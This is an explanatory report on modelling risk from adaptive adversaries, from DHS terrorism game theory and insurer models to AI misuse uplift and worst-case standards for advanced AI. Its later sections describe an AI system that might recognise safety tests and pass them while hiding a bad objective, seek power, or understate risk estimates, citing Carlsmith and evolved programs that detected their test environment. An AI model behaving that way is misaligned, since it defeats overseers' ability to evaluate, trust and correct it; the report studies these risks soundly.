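In *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the report, Brown, Carlyle and Wood proposed a three-move model for spending decisions. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then uses the resources those investments provided to limit the damage. The three authors assumed that the attacker sees the investments because such large spending cannot be hidden from taxpayers, and therefore from terrorists.

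In their numerical example, each of three possible attacks does 10 units of damage if there is no defence. One defensive option costs 2 units of money and, after the emergency response, reduces the damage from the three attacks to 9, 5 and 7. The average falls from 10 to 7, but an attacker who can see the defence uses the first attack and does 9. Another option costs 3 units of money and reduces the damage to 6, 6.5 and 6.5. The average is only slightly lower than with the cheaper option, but the worst attack does 6.5 instead of 9. The attack probabilities are now a result of the calculation, because the attacker's best plan is to choose between the last two attacks with equal odds.

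All these models depend on assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows. The committee assumed that he wants whatever the defender most wants to avoid, citing a captured al-Qaeda training manual. If he wants something else, the defender does at least as well as the model predicts, because no other aim would lead him to do more damage with the same options. His knowledge is a bigger difficulty. DHS objected that terrorists would not know which early choices lead to the most deaths, when the government's own models could not always predict this. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller (2015) found behavioural evidence that terrorists are neither fully rational nor irrational. An attacker who misjudges his options does less damage than the model allows for, but one who thinks of an option the analysts left out may do more, and none of the committee's models can rule this out.

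### The damage function at the best response

The loss from the river depended on its height *h* and the defence *d*, and the loss from the burglar on his best response to *d*. If *G*(*a*, *d*) is what an opponent gains from attack *a*, that response, *a*\*(*d*), is the attack that makes *G* largest. The damage function against him becomes

*D*(*d*) = *L*(*a*\*(*d*), *d*).

A climate economist can feed the temperature from a physical forecast into a damage function. With an adversary, the damage *D*(*d*) depends only on the defence *d*, because the defence determines which attack the adversary chooses. Past losses therefore show *D* only for the defences people had at the time.

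If attacks and defences can both vary smoothly, the effect of a little more defence is

d*D*/d*d* = ∂*L*/∂*d* + (∂*L*/∂*a*) × (d*a*\*/d*d*).

The term ∂*L*/∂*d* is the change in harm if the attack stays the same, and the product that follows it is the change in harm caused by the attacker altering the attack. The product is zero for a river, and analysts who model terrorists the way they model rivers leave it out. Jones's models of spending on AI safety can be right about an opponent only if his estimate of the spending's effectiveness already accounts for the opponent's response.

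In a zero-sum contest, *G* and *L* are the same function. The product is then zero for small changes, because the attacker has already chosen the attack that maximizes *L*, and a slightly different attack would barely change the loss. Extra defence that makes no single attack worse also can't increase the loss in such a contest. If *G* and *L* differ, the product can be positive or negative, and a sensible precaution can increase the loss, as it did when the family moved its jewels to the bank and the burglar took the copper pipes.

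### Concentrating or spreading the money

Inert hazards and adversaries can call for quite different ways of dividing a budget. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, considered a defender with limited money to protect several sites, where each unit of money reduces the loss at a site by a fixed amount. They found that the defender should concentrate the money where it has the greatest effect when the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the loss at the most vulnerable site or sites when the threat is an opponent. Neither solution matches the common practice of dividing a budget in proportion to risk.

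The following example uses numbers invented for this report. An attack would cause a loss of 100 at site A, 60 at site B or 50 at site C. Each unit of money spent at A or C reduces the loss there by 1, and each unit spent at B reduces it by 2. The budget is 60.

Suppose one of the three sites will be struck at random, with equal chances. Spending reduces losses twice as much at B as elsewhere, so the defender spends 30 at B and reduces the loss there to zero. The other 30 could go to A or C with the same effect on average. If it goes to A, the losses at A, B and C are 70, 0 and 50, and the expected loss is 40. An opponent who could choose the site would strike A and inflict a loss of 70.

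Against the opponent, the defender should always spend the next unit on whichever site would currently lose the most. The first 40 units go to A and bring it down to 60, level with B. Another 10 at A and 5 at B reduce both to 50, level with C. The last 5 units lower all three sites by 2. The defender has then spent 52 on A, 6 on B and 2 on C. Nobody can predict where the opponent will strike, but the loss would be 48 at any of the sites.

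| Plan | Spent on A, B, C | Loss at A, B, C | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0, 0, 0 | 100, 60, 50 | 70 | 100 |
| Best against chance | 30, 30, 0 | 70, 0, 50 | 40 | 70 |
| In proportion to the possible loss | 28.6, 17.1, 14.3 | 71.4, 25.7, 35.7 | 44.3 | 71.4 |
| Best against an opponent | 52, 6, 2 | 48, 48, 48 | 48 | 48 |

Preparing for chance and meeting an opponent is a worse mistake than the reverse. A defender who prepares for an opponent and meets only chance loses 48 on average instead of 40, while one who prepares for chance and meets an opponent loses 70 instead of 48. In this example, the proportional plan is worse than the plan for chance by both measures.

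An opponent makes attacks more harmful but can also make defence more worthwhile. In the example, the best use of 60 units reduces the expected loss from a random strike by 30 and the loss from an opponent's strike by 52. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) gives a similar but more general result for a defender who can protect only some of many targets. Random attacks mostly hit undefended targets, so the defences rarely matter. A deliberate attacker goes for the most valuable targets, which the defender can identify and protect.

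### When the attacker knows more than the defender

The attacker in Golany and colleagues' problem takes the defence into account. But an attacker can also mislead a conventional analysis without looking at the defence, if he finds out something the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox (2011) showed this in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* with two attack plans, A and B, which could be attacks on two ports. Both sides believe that A has a 30 per cent chance of success and B a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which reduces the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which reduces the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed and chooses the plan with the better chance.

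A conventional analyst predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends heavy protection there. This saves an expected 540,000 lives (60 per cent of 900,000), while light protection at both ports would save 480,000. But suppose the attacker can test B beforehand and find out for certain whether an attack there would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, and he then carries it out. Otherwise he turns to A, where an attack still has a 30 per cent chance of working. Heavy protection at B again saves 540,000 lives. Light protection at both ports now saves 576,000, because it also saves 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 96,000, when the attacker turns to A. The conventional advice is therefore wrong, although the analyst's probabilities were correct given what the defender knew.

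The result depends on what the attacker can test. Brown and Cox also considered an attacker who can test neither plan decisively, and one who can test both and prefers A if both would work. The expected deaths can be calculated from their figures.

| What the attacker can test | Heavy protection at B | Light protection at both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 180,000 | 144,000 |
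| Both plans | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies has no single correct probability for an attack on A. Brown and Cox recommended listing all the probabilities that fit what the defender knows, then choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss (the minimax rule). Here the rule favours light protection at both ports, which has a worst case of 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 342,000 for the alternative.

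They also suggested that the defender in this example is safest when the attacker can test both plans, because he will then sometimes find that neither would work and decide not to attack. Testing both plans does reduce the chance that he attacks, from 100 to 72 per cent. But the attacks he gives up would have failed, so giving them up does not reduce his chance of success, which is 72 per cent if he can test both plans and 60 per cent if he can test neither.

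Brown and Cox criticized a formula that DHS and its supporters used, in which risk is the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, times its consequences. The probability of success is hard to estimate when the attacker chooses when to strike. Suppose the chance of success at a target varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A storm that struck the target on a random day would do damage half the time. An attacker who strikes on the first day when the chance is at least 50 per cent will succeed three times in four, after waiting two days on average. One who waits for at least 90 per cent will succeed 95 times in 100 against the same target and defences, after about ten days.

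Publishing the analysis can make matters worse. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. One attacker might avoid the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, and choose the third. The attacks the experts thought most likely would then have no chance of happening. Another attacker, unsure what would succeed, might copy whatever the experts ranked first, so the ranking would come true even if they had drawn it up at random. By contrast, publishing a map of earthquake risk has no effect on where the next earthquake happens. The government had classified the 2006 assessment as secret and released only parts of it, so terrorists could hardly have read the ranking, but they could have seen what the government bought because of it.

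### Displacement

Analysts call it displacement when defences at one place or against one method lead an attacker to switch to a less defended one. How often real attackers do this is an empirical question, but the possibility changes the calculation in the two-port example. Suppose that the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible, not merely to succeed, and can see the defence but can test nothing. If the defender protects B heavily, an attack there would kill 60,000 people on average, so the attacker chooses A and kills 300,000. The conventional analyst would have expected 60,000 deaths, a fifth of the true figure. Light protection at both ports would limit the deaths to 120,000.

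Records of past attacks may not reveal the danger. Brown and Cox invented a history of about 2,100 attacks of two types. Type A succeeded 46 per cent of the time and type B 11 per cent, so a defender with money to improve one set of defences would naturally choose those against A. The attackers, however, know that only some of them are highly trained.

| Attackers | Type A: successes/attempts | Type B: successes/attempts |
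|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500/1,000 (50%) | 10/11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5/100 (5%) | 100/1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505/1,100 (46%) | 110/1,011 (11%) |

For both groups, type B is almost twice as likely to succeed as type A. It looks harder in the combined figures only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. If better defences against A pushed all 1,100 of its attackers to B, a defender using B's combined rate would expect about 120 successes, but there would be about 919.

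The elite attackers' success rate with B comes from only eleven attempts, so with real data a defender would be right to doubt it. It is also odd that they chose A in 1,000 cases out of 1,011 if B is so much easier for them. Perhaps a successful A was worth more to them. In that case a modest improvement in the defences against A might not change their choice, and a larger one might push them to B, where they would succeed more often but gain less from each success. To predict what a defence will do, the analyst has to know what the attackers were trying to achieve as well as how often they succeeded.

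### How hard the attacker tries

An attacker can also stay with the same target and change his effort. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, modelled a government that divides money between the two hazards. In their model, the chance of damage from a natural disaster depends only on the spending against it, but the chance of damage from terrorism depends on both the defender's spending *d* and the attacker's effort *a*. In one illustration, the chance of damage from terrorism is *a*/(10(*a* + *d* + *c*)), where *c* is the target's security before any spending. A successful attack is worth *u* to the attacker, and each unit of effort costs him 1. He adds effort until another unit would bring him no more than it costs, so his best response is √(*u*(*d* + *c*)/10) − (*d* + *c*), or zero if that is negative.

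If *u* is less than ten times *c*, he never attacks. If it is between ten and forty times *c*, his effort falls steadily as the defence grows. If it is more than forty times *c*, his effort rises and then falls as the defence grows, because a valuable target is worth extra effort when the defences are moderate but not when they are very strong. With *u* at 500 and *c* at 1, two of the values they used, the formula gives these results.

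| Defender's spending | Attacker's effort | Chance of damage | Chance if his effort had stayed at 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 11.5 | 12.5 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 8.4 | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| 49 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |

If the defender spends 11.5, the attacker doubles his effort, so the spending achieves only about two thirds of what an analyst who held that effort fixed would expect. If the defender spends 49, the attacker gives up, which the same analyst would not predict. The attacker's extra effort never completely cancels the defence in this example, since the chance of damage falls all the way down the column. Zhuang and Bier meant the model to show the general pattern and did not expect it to guide particular decisions, because its quantities are hard to estimate. They also assumed that each side knows the other's values and costs.

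Zhuang and Bier also showed that the defender does at least as well when the attacker can see the defences as when both sides choose without seeing the other's decision, if the attacker has a single best response to those defences. This doesn't contradict Brown and Cox's warning about published rankings. A visible wall may deter an attacker, but an attacker who sees a list of the attacks the defender expects can also work out which ones the defender doesn't expect.

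## The view that probabilities still work against an adaptive opponent

The Department of Homeland Security had told its critics that its experts already allowed for terrorists' aims when estimating probabilities. Ezell, Bennett, von Winterfeldt and colleagues (2010) developed that answer into a general defence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They treat every probability as a degree of belief, given what somebody knows. A probability in this sense doesn't describe a random process, so it applies to decisions as well as to storms. If a coin has landed under a cup, the result is settled, but someone who hasn't looked can still reasonably call heads an even chance. In the same way, an analyst can give odds on whether a terrorist group is planning an attack, even though the group already knows.

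Analysts who hold this view measure risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, the formula that Brown and Cox criticized. They estimate the odds under the present defences as a baseline, then estimate them again whenever the defences change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts see a 4 per cent chance each year of an attack on a harbour, and that an attack would succeed half the time and kill 1,000 people if it did. The expected loss is 20 lives a year. New scanners would cut the chance of success to 20 per cent, and if nothing else changed, the expected loss would fall to 8. But when the analysts re-estimate the chance of attack with the scanners in place, they see a 1 per cent chance at the harbour and a 3 per cent chance at a railway station they had thought safe, where an attack would succeed half the time and kill 600 people if it did. The expected loss is now 2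 lives a year at the harbour and 9 at the station, so the scanners save an expected 9 lives a year instead of 12.

In the earlier notation for the river and the burglar, the expected loss is the sum of *p*(*a*|*d*) × *L*(*a*, *d*) over all possible attacks, where *p*(*a*|*d*) is the probability of attack *a* given defence *d*. This formula applies to a river, to a burglar who is certain to choose his best response, and to every case in between, so the dispute is about where *p*(*a*|*d*) should come from. Ezell and his co-authors would ask experts for it, while the National Research Council's committee would derive it from a model of the attacker's choice.

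Ezell and his co-authors doubted that game trees would do better, mainly because the opponent's aims and knowledge are themselves uncertain. A game tree lays out each side's moves in order and assumes that each side picks the branch it prefers, so the analyst has to know those preferences. If an analyst thinks that a group values one target at 51 and another at 49, the tree gives an attack on the first target a probability of 1. If the true values are reversed, the analyst is certain of the wrong target, and an expert who judged the two targets about equally likely would have given better advice.

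Statisticians who study conflict have made related complaints about game theory. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) note that it usually assumes each side knows the other's beliefs and knows that the other knows its own, which is unrealistic when opponents conceal what they think. They also find that game theory tends to recommend expensive protection because it assumes an opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, while many opponents are less ruthless or less calculating.

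A government considering ten security measures can combine them in 1,024 ways, and its experts would have to estimate the odds again for each combination. Experts also tend to focus on the threats they know best. Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, interviewed specialists and found that some experts on bioterrorism focused more on biological threats than experts on nuclear weapons did. Some admitted that, when comparing threats, they had not really tried to account for how likely the less familiar scenarios were.

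### Turning an attacker's aims into odds

Paté-Cornell and Guikema's model mixes probabilistic risk assessment with elements of game theory. Analysts score how attractive each kind of successful attack would be to a given group, based on its symbolism, destructiveness and political effect. They combine this score with their guess at how likely the group thinks it is to succeed, which gives the group's expected utility for each kind of attack. They assume that the group chooses each kind with a probability equal to its share of the total expected utility. Finally, they multiply that probability by the chance that the group attempts any attack, their own estimate of the chosen attack's chance of success, and the harm it would do to the United States.

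In their illustration, which uses only fictitious numbers, a group of Islamic fundamentalists has a 40 per cent chance of attempting an attack in a given period and a group of disgruntled Americans has a 10 per cent chance. The first three columns of figures describe the fundamentalist group, and the last adds the two groups together.

| Weapon | Expected utility to the group | Probability of choosing it | Chance of success, in the analysts' view | Harm if it succeeds | Expected harm, both groups |
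|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warhead | 0.27 | 1% | 50% | 10,000 | 20 |
| Dirty bomb | 5.6 | 21% | 20% | 10 | 0.18 |
| Smallpox | 8.3 | 31% | 60% | 100 | 8.6 |
| Conventional weapons | 12.2 | 47% | 90% | 10 | 2.1 |

Conventional attacks are the most likely, but the warhead accounts for about two thirds of the expected harm. Paté-Cornell and Guikema wrote that analysts who knew a group's preferences with certainty could give its favourite attack a probability of 1. Both groups would then use conventional weapons, and the total expected harm would be about 4 instead of 31. Most of the total therefore comes from uncertainty about what the groups want. The model represents that uncertainty crudely, because it calculates the 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack from the scores without any estimate of how wrong they might be.

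The result also depends heavily on what the group believes. In the example, the fundamentalists think a warhead attack has a 1 per cent chance of success, while the analysts put it at 50 per cent. If the group adopted the analysts' estimate, it would choose a warhead about a third of the time, and the expected harm from warheads would rise from 20 to about 680.

Paté-Cornell and Guikema let the attackers adapt only between periods. In a larger version of the example, the attackers' beliefs about what the government will protect stay the same whichever measure it chooses, and the analysts compare the measures on that basis. After each period, the analysts are supposed to update the whole model to reflect what each side has learned from the other's moves. Paté-Cornell and Guikema describe this stage but do not work it out with numbers.

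### Putting probabilities on the opponent's reasoning

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, went further in combining statistics with game theory. Their defender uses probabilities to describe the attacker's aims and beliefs, without needing to know them. A computer draws one possible attacker from that description and works out which attack would serve him best against a given defence. It repeats this many times, and the share of draws that lead to each attack becomes its probability, *p*(*a*|*d*). The defender then picks the defence with the best expected result.

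The following example uses invented numbers. An attack on an embassy would kill 100 people and an attack on a railway would kill 300. Each would succeed half the time. The defender believes that the attackers value a success at the embassy 1 to 5 times as much as one at the railway, with every value in that range equally likely. The attackers can see the defences, and defending either place halves the chance of success there.

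| Defence | Chance that they attack the embassy | Expected deaths under the defender's beliefs | Expected deaths if the odds of attack stayed at the baseline | Expected deaths if attackers wanted the most deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Embassy only | 75% | 56 | 25 | 150 |
| Railway only | 100% | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Both | 100% | 25 | 25 | 75 |

Protecting only the embassy slightly increases the expected deaths, because a quarter of the possible attackers would switch to the railway. An analyst who kept the baseline odds would expect the same measure to halve the deaths. One who assumed that the attackers wanted to kill as many people as possible would protect only the railway, which achieves nothing if they prefer the embassy. Given the defender's beliefs, it is better to protect both places or neither, but this conclusion is only as reliable as those beliefs.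 If the factor could not exceed 3, half of the possible attackers would switch, and protecting only the embassy would raise the expected deaths to 88.

Banks and colleagues divide the defender's uncertainty into three parts. The outcome could depend on chance even if the defender knew what both sides would do. The defender is also unsure of the opponent's aims, beliefs and resources. And the defender may not know whether the opponent makes decisions by careful calculation, habit or some other rule. The defender can give each rule a probability too, such as a one-in-three chance that the opponent isn't thinking strategically at all.

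If the attacker cannot see the defence, he has to predict it. The defender then has to predict that prediction, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects him to do, and so on without end. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, suggest that the defender should stop at the level where there is no more information to use, and spread the remaining probability without favouring any option. In their numerical example, the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of being clever enough to analyse the defender's problem and a 20 per cent chance of being another type, whose reasoning the defender doesn't know. After 1,000 simulated attackers, one defence has an expected utility of 77 and the other 15.

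Banks and colleagues report that people rarely reason more than two levels deep except in highly structured games such as chess. This helps to justify ending the analysis early when the attackers are human. Because the finding is about people, a defender would need separate evidence before relying on it against an AI system.

Adversarial risk analysis produces the probability of an attack as an output, as the committee demanded, but it requires probabilities for the attacker's aims as an input. When the attacker can see the defence, it gives the same answer as a standard type of game in which the defender is unsure what kind of attacker they face, so the two camps are closer than their arguments suggest. The approach gives no probability to an attack that nobody has listed. It gives zero probability to any attack that the defender believes is always worse for the attacker than some alternative,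 so a confident but mistaken defender will ignore that attack.

### What insurers did

After September 2001, insurers had to decide quickly what to charge for terrorism cover. In March 2002, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter published *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, which proposed borrowing game theory and search theory from wartime military research. According to Insurance Journal (2002), Guy Carpenter promoted the paper by remarking that storms will not change course after somebody builds a seawall. That September, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which builds catastrophe models for insurers, launched a terrorism model designed by the mathematician Gordon Woo. Insurance Journal's *RMS Unveils Game Theory-Based Terrorism Risk Model* (2002) describes game theory as central to the model, but adds that RMS also drew on the judgement of senior American officials.

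Woo used game theory to weight targets. Woo wrote in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* that terrorists follow the path of least resistance, and so move towards the weapons and targets with the weakest barriers to success. Insurers therefore had to consider how well protected a building was compared with other attractive targets, as well as how badly an explosion would damage it.

He did not claim to predict the next attack. An insurer needs the chance of a loss over some months, and it can price earthquake cover in California without knowing when the next earthquake will come. But he argued that very large attacks do not occur at random in the way a simple earthquake model assumes, because governments tighten security afterwards and terrorists may wait for it to relax. In his simplest model, large attacks succeed only when security is relaxed, and each success leads to a period of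 strict security. If relaxed security lasts two years on average before an attack succeeds, and strict security lasts four, there is one large attack every six years on average. If the government keeps security strict for eight years, there is one every ten.

The same forces affect the size of plots. The business magazine CFO reported in 2014 that RMS gave a plot with ten members only a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection. If each extra member adds the same risk of discovery, a plot with nineteen members, the number of hijackers in 2001, would have about a 0.3 per cent chance.

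Better security can reduce an insurer's losses without reducing society's. Woo (2005), in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, expected better security at insured commercial buildings to push attackers towards public transport, which would move the burden from insurers to the public sector. A government can't count that shift as a fall in risk, although an insurer reasonably can.

The market had limited confidence in these models. Catastrophe bonds lose value if a specified disaster happens. Investors had bought them for hurricanes and earthquakes, but Woo acknowledged that nobody had yet issued one for terrorism in the United States. In 2014, an insurance economist quoted by CFO still thought that estimating the frequency of attacks accurately was extremely difficult and perhaps often impossible. Insurers nevertheless sold terrorism cover, with government support. This shows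 that the models were useful for setting prices, but not that their probabilities were right.

### Risk models for AI misuse

Analysts who estimate the danger from people misusing AI have also started from a baseline, but they revise it when AI systems improve, not when defences do. In the method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analysts choose a scenario and break its yearly harm into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that each necessary tactic works, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Then they choose indicators of what AI systems can do, such as scores on standard tests, and ask experts how the factors would change at different scores. The increase due to AI is called uplift. Each answer includes a range of uncertainty,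 and a computer samples from the ranges many times to produce a distribution for the total risk.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to cyber attacks. It divides each attack into tactics using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, and takes its indicators from Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of AI systems' hacking skill. It links the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities of each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. The results include the proportional increase in expected harm, each factor's share of that increase, and the tactics that benefit most from AI.

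An invented example shows how such a result arises. Without AI, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year to extort money from companies. They have to break in, take control of the network and lock the files, and they succeed at these steps 20, 50 and 50 per cent of the time. About 5 per cent of attempts therefore succeed, and at £200,000 for each success the yearly harm is £10 million. Experts then estimate that AI systems with a certain test score would raise the number of groups to 120 and the attempts to 15 each, and would raise the success rates of the first two steps to 30 and 60 per cent. The yearly harm rises to £32.4 million, or 3.24 times the baseline, because the total number of attempts and the overall success rate each rise by a factor of 1.8.

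The experts' uncertainty can change the average increase in harm as well as widen the range. Suppose that each of those two factors is equally likely to be 1.2 or 2.4. If they vary independently, the average increase is still 3.24 times, but if a more helpful AI raises both together, the average is 3.6 times. An analyst who asks experts for each factor separately therefore also has to ask how the two vary together.

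In this kind of model, attackers can adapt to better AI, because the number of attackers, their attempts and their choice of targets can all change with the test scores. The model does not explicitly represent how attackers respond to a new defence, because it ties these factors to what AI systems can do. Suppose that companies in the example buy software that halves the groups' chance of taking control of a network. With everything else fixed, the yearly harm falls from £32.4 million to £16.2 million. But if the groups can switch to another method that works 7 per cent of the time, they will prefer it to the old one, which now works 4.5 per cent of the time. The harm is then £25.2 million, and the software has achieved less than half of the expected benefit. An expert's estimate may already allow for such a switch, but nobody can tell from the estimate alone.

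Adversarial risk analysis can model the switch explicitly. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) assigns probabilities to an unintentional physical threat but treats a cyber attack as a decision the attacker makes after considering his own gains. Applied to AI, this approach would require experts to estimate what criminals want and know, in addition to how much AI helps them. Models of AI risk would be harder to build this way, but they could be used to compare defences as well as to track a rising danger.

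The same approach is weaker for biological weapons. Criminals attack computers constantly, so analysts can check a baseline for cyber attacks against a long record. Biological attacks that kill large numbers of people have been so rare that the baseline would have to come almost entirely from experts, as it did in the 2006 assessment. Multiplying that baseline by an uplift of three would give an equally uncertain result.

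*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also compares estimates by human experts and language models. Language models can produce far more estimates than a panel of people, which would make it easier to re-estimate the odds for every combination of defences. Analysts can judge those estimates by their accuracy if the opponent is a human criminal, but if the danger is a misaligned AI, they would also have to ask whether a model similar to the suspected one had a reason to understate the risk.

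## The view that advanced AI must meet worst-case standards

Some researchers think that the developers of advanced AI should adopt the standard used in computer security, which is to judge a defence against an optimizing adversary by its weakest point. An adversary that may try to mislead people is harder to check than an instrument such as a thermometer, and computer-security engineers have worked with that difficulty for decades.

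### Satan's computer

The Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham gave the problem its best-known name in their 1995 paper "Programming Satan's Computer". The paper is about how computers prove their identity to each other by exchanging messages over a network that an opponent may control. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted this work with two easier kinds of programming. In ordinary programming, people keep working until the computer does what they want. A reliable program also has to survive random errors, and Schneier called the machine it runs on Murphy's computer. A secure program has to survive someone who can keep trying to make it fail in the worst way at the worst time.

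Suppose a computer detects errors by adding a 32-bit checksum, a number calculated from the message's contents, to each message it sends. If static on the line scrambles a message at random, the checksum will still match about once in four billion times. An opponent who alters the message can calculate a new checksum for the altered version, so it matches every time. To prevent this, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

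Schneier wrote that security engineers have to work out "not how something works, but how something can be made to not work", a habit engineers call the security mindset. Most people who read a shop's returns policy see how to return a pair of shoes. Someone with the security mindset also sees that a thief could return shoes just stolen from the shelf, and doesn't need to know how many thieves have thought of it.

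### A system that might try to pass the test

The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the contrast between inert hazards and adversaries to AI. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what they could do with power over people. If such a system had the wrong objectives, it might seek power because power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith called the damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it up.

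The same difference affects what people can learn from a test. Planes, rockets and nuclear plants may be dangerous and complicated, but they never try to look safer than they are. If passing a safety test would help an AI system achieve its objectives, the system would have a reason to pass, whatever it would do afterwards. Carlsmith thought computer security was perhaps the closest parallel among familiar technologies.

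A test can give much weaker evidence of safety if the system can usually tell when people are testing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new system has a 10 per cent chance of a serious hidden fault, and that a test exposes an ordinary fault nine times in ten. If the system passes, the chance of a fault falls to about 1 per cent. But if the fault is a bad objective in a system that can usually recognise tests, the test might expose it only one time in twenty. A pass would then lower the chance only to about 9.5 per cent. Passing ten independent tests would make an ordinary fault extremely unlikely, but would still leave about a 6 per cent chance of the bad objective.

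Carlsmith described an experiment in which even simple programs defeated a test. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was evolving self-copying programs and wanted to limit how fast they multiplied. After each mutation, he measured the new program's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there. When Ofria randomized the test's inputs, they evolved to speed up their copying only some of the time, so some of them passed. These programs adapted blindly, as bacteria do, but a system that could plan might pass the test at the first attempt.

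Carlsmith also expected people to struggle to predict a system that was much better than them at planning, and to have less room for trial and error. Engineers made bridges and planes safe partly by learning from failures that did limited harm, but a system that could copy itself and gain power might become harder to stop after the first failure. He left open whether sophisticated systems would try to deceive their testers.

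### How search magnifies small errors

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, began with a puzzle about the number 82,000, which contains only 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody has proved whether any number greater than 1 has this property in base 6 as well. A scientist would say that none exists, because the chance that every digit is 0 or 1 shrinks exponentially as numbers get longer, and searches of every number of up to 2,000 digits have found none. Garrabrant thought that anyone who wanted the right answer should trust the scientist, and he would take the same attitude to an asteroid, a plague or global warming.

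He thought AI was different because optimization makes unlikely things likely. A number drawn at random from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has about a 0.003 per cent chance of exceeding 4. (Garrabrant gave 0.006 per cent, which is the chance of a number above 4 or below −4.) The largest of 10,000 such draws has about a 27 per cent chance of exceeding 4, and the largest of a million is almost certain to.

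Search can also turn a tiny change in the target into a completely different result. In Garrabrant's second example, someone draws numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. The top of the range is 0.002 further from 0.499 than the bottom is. With ten draws, the winner is above 0.499 about 51 per cent of the time. With 1,000 draws, this rises to about 93 per cent, and with a million the winner is almost certainly very close to 1. If they had kept the number furthest from 0.501 instead, the winner of a million draws would almost certainly have been very close to 0.

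Garrabrant stressed that this happens with any strong optimization, whether or not anyone is hostile. Developers train an AI system by adjusting it many times to raise a score. A small error in the score might do little harm after a few adjustments, but after many, the developers may end up with a system that scores well mainly because of the error.

A reviewer of the post objected that the puzzle supports the opposite conclusion, because no amount of intelligence can find a number that doesn't exist. The objection is fair, and it limits the argument to failures that exist. But the puzzle concerns one exact property, while an AI system that accepts text or images has to handle more possible inputs than anyone could check. It would be surprising if none of them caused a failure.

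### One failure in a million

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system fails on one input in a million. Developers who test it on 10,000 random inputs have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure. An opponent who can examine ten million inputs before acting will almost certainly find one that makes the system fail.

| Inputs tried | Chance of finding at least one failure |
|---|---|
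| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

If the developers see no failures in 10,000 tests, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the system fails on fewer than about one input in 3,300. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure.

The failure rate of one in a million is still useful for predicting harm from ordinary use. If a million customers each use the system once a year and each failure costs £1,000, the expected loss is £1,000 a year. But an opponent who has found an input that causes a failure can reuse it, and if he enters it a million times before anyone notices, the loss is £1 billion.

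Developers can fix the failures they find, but how much this helps depends on how many separate weaknesses the system has. If a single weakness causes every failure, developers who also try ten million inputs will almost certainly find and fix it, and the opponent will find nothing. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 weaknesses, each affecting one input in a billion. Ten million tests will reveal about ten of them. After the developers fix those, the opponent still has a 99.995 per cent chance of finding one of the remaining 990. Developers who find ten failures with ten different causes should therefore still worry after fixing them all.

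These figures favor the defender because they are calculated for an opponent who searches blindly. An opponent who can tell which of two inputs came closer to causing a failure can build on that one, and so may need far fewer attempts.

### What worst-case standards do not require

People who want worst-case standards need not believe that every imaginable attack is possible. Cryptographers, for example, specify what an opponent knows and how much computing he can do, then judge a design by the best attack within those limits. A 128-bit key, a secret number used in encryption, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an opponent making a billion billion guesses a second for a thousand years would have about one chance in ten billion of finding it. This approach can fail if an opponent gets around the limits, for instance by stealing the key from a careless employee.

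Carlsmith also distinguished two standards for AI. Under the stricter one, a system must not seek power in unintended ways in any physically possible situation. Under the practical one, it must not do so in the situations it will actually encounter, so developers can help to meet this standard by limiting what the system can do and where people use it. He thought the stricter standard would be very difficult to reach, but warned that anyone who relies on the practical one is controlling a system that would take power given the right opportunity.

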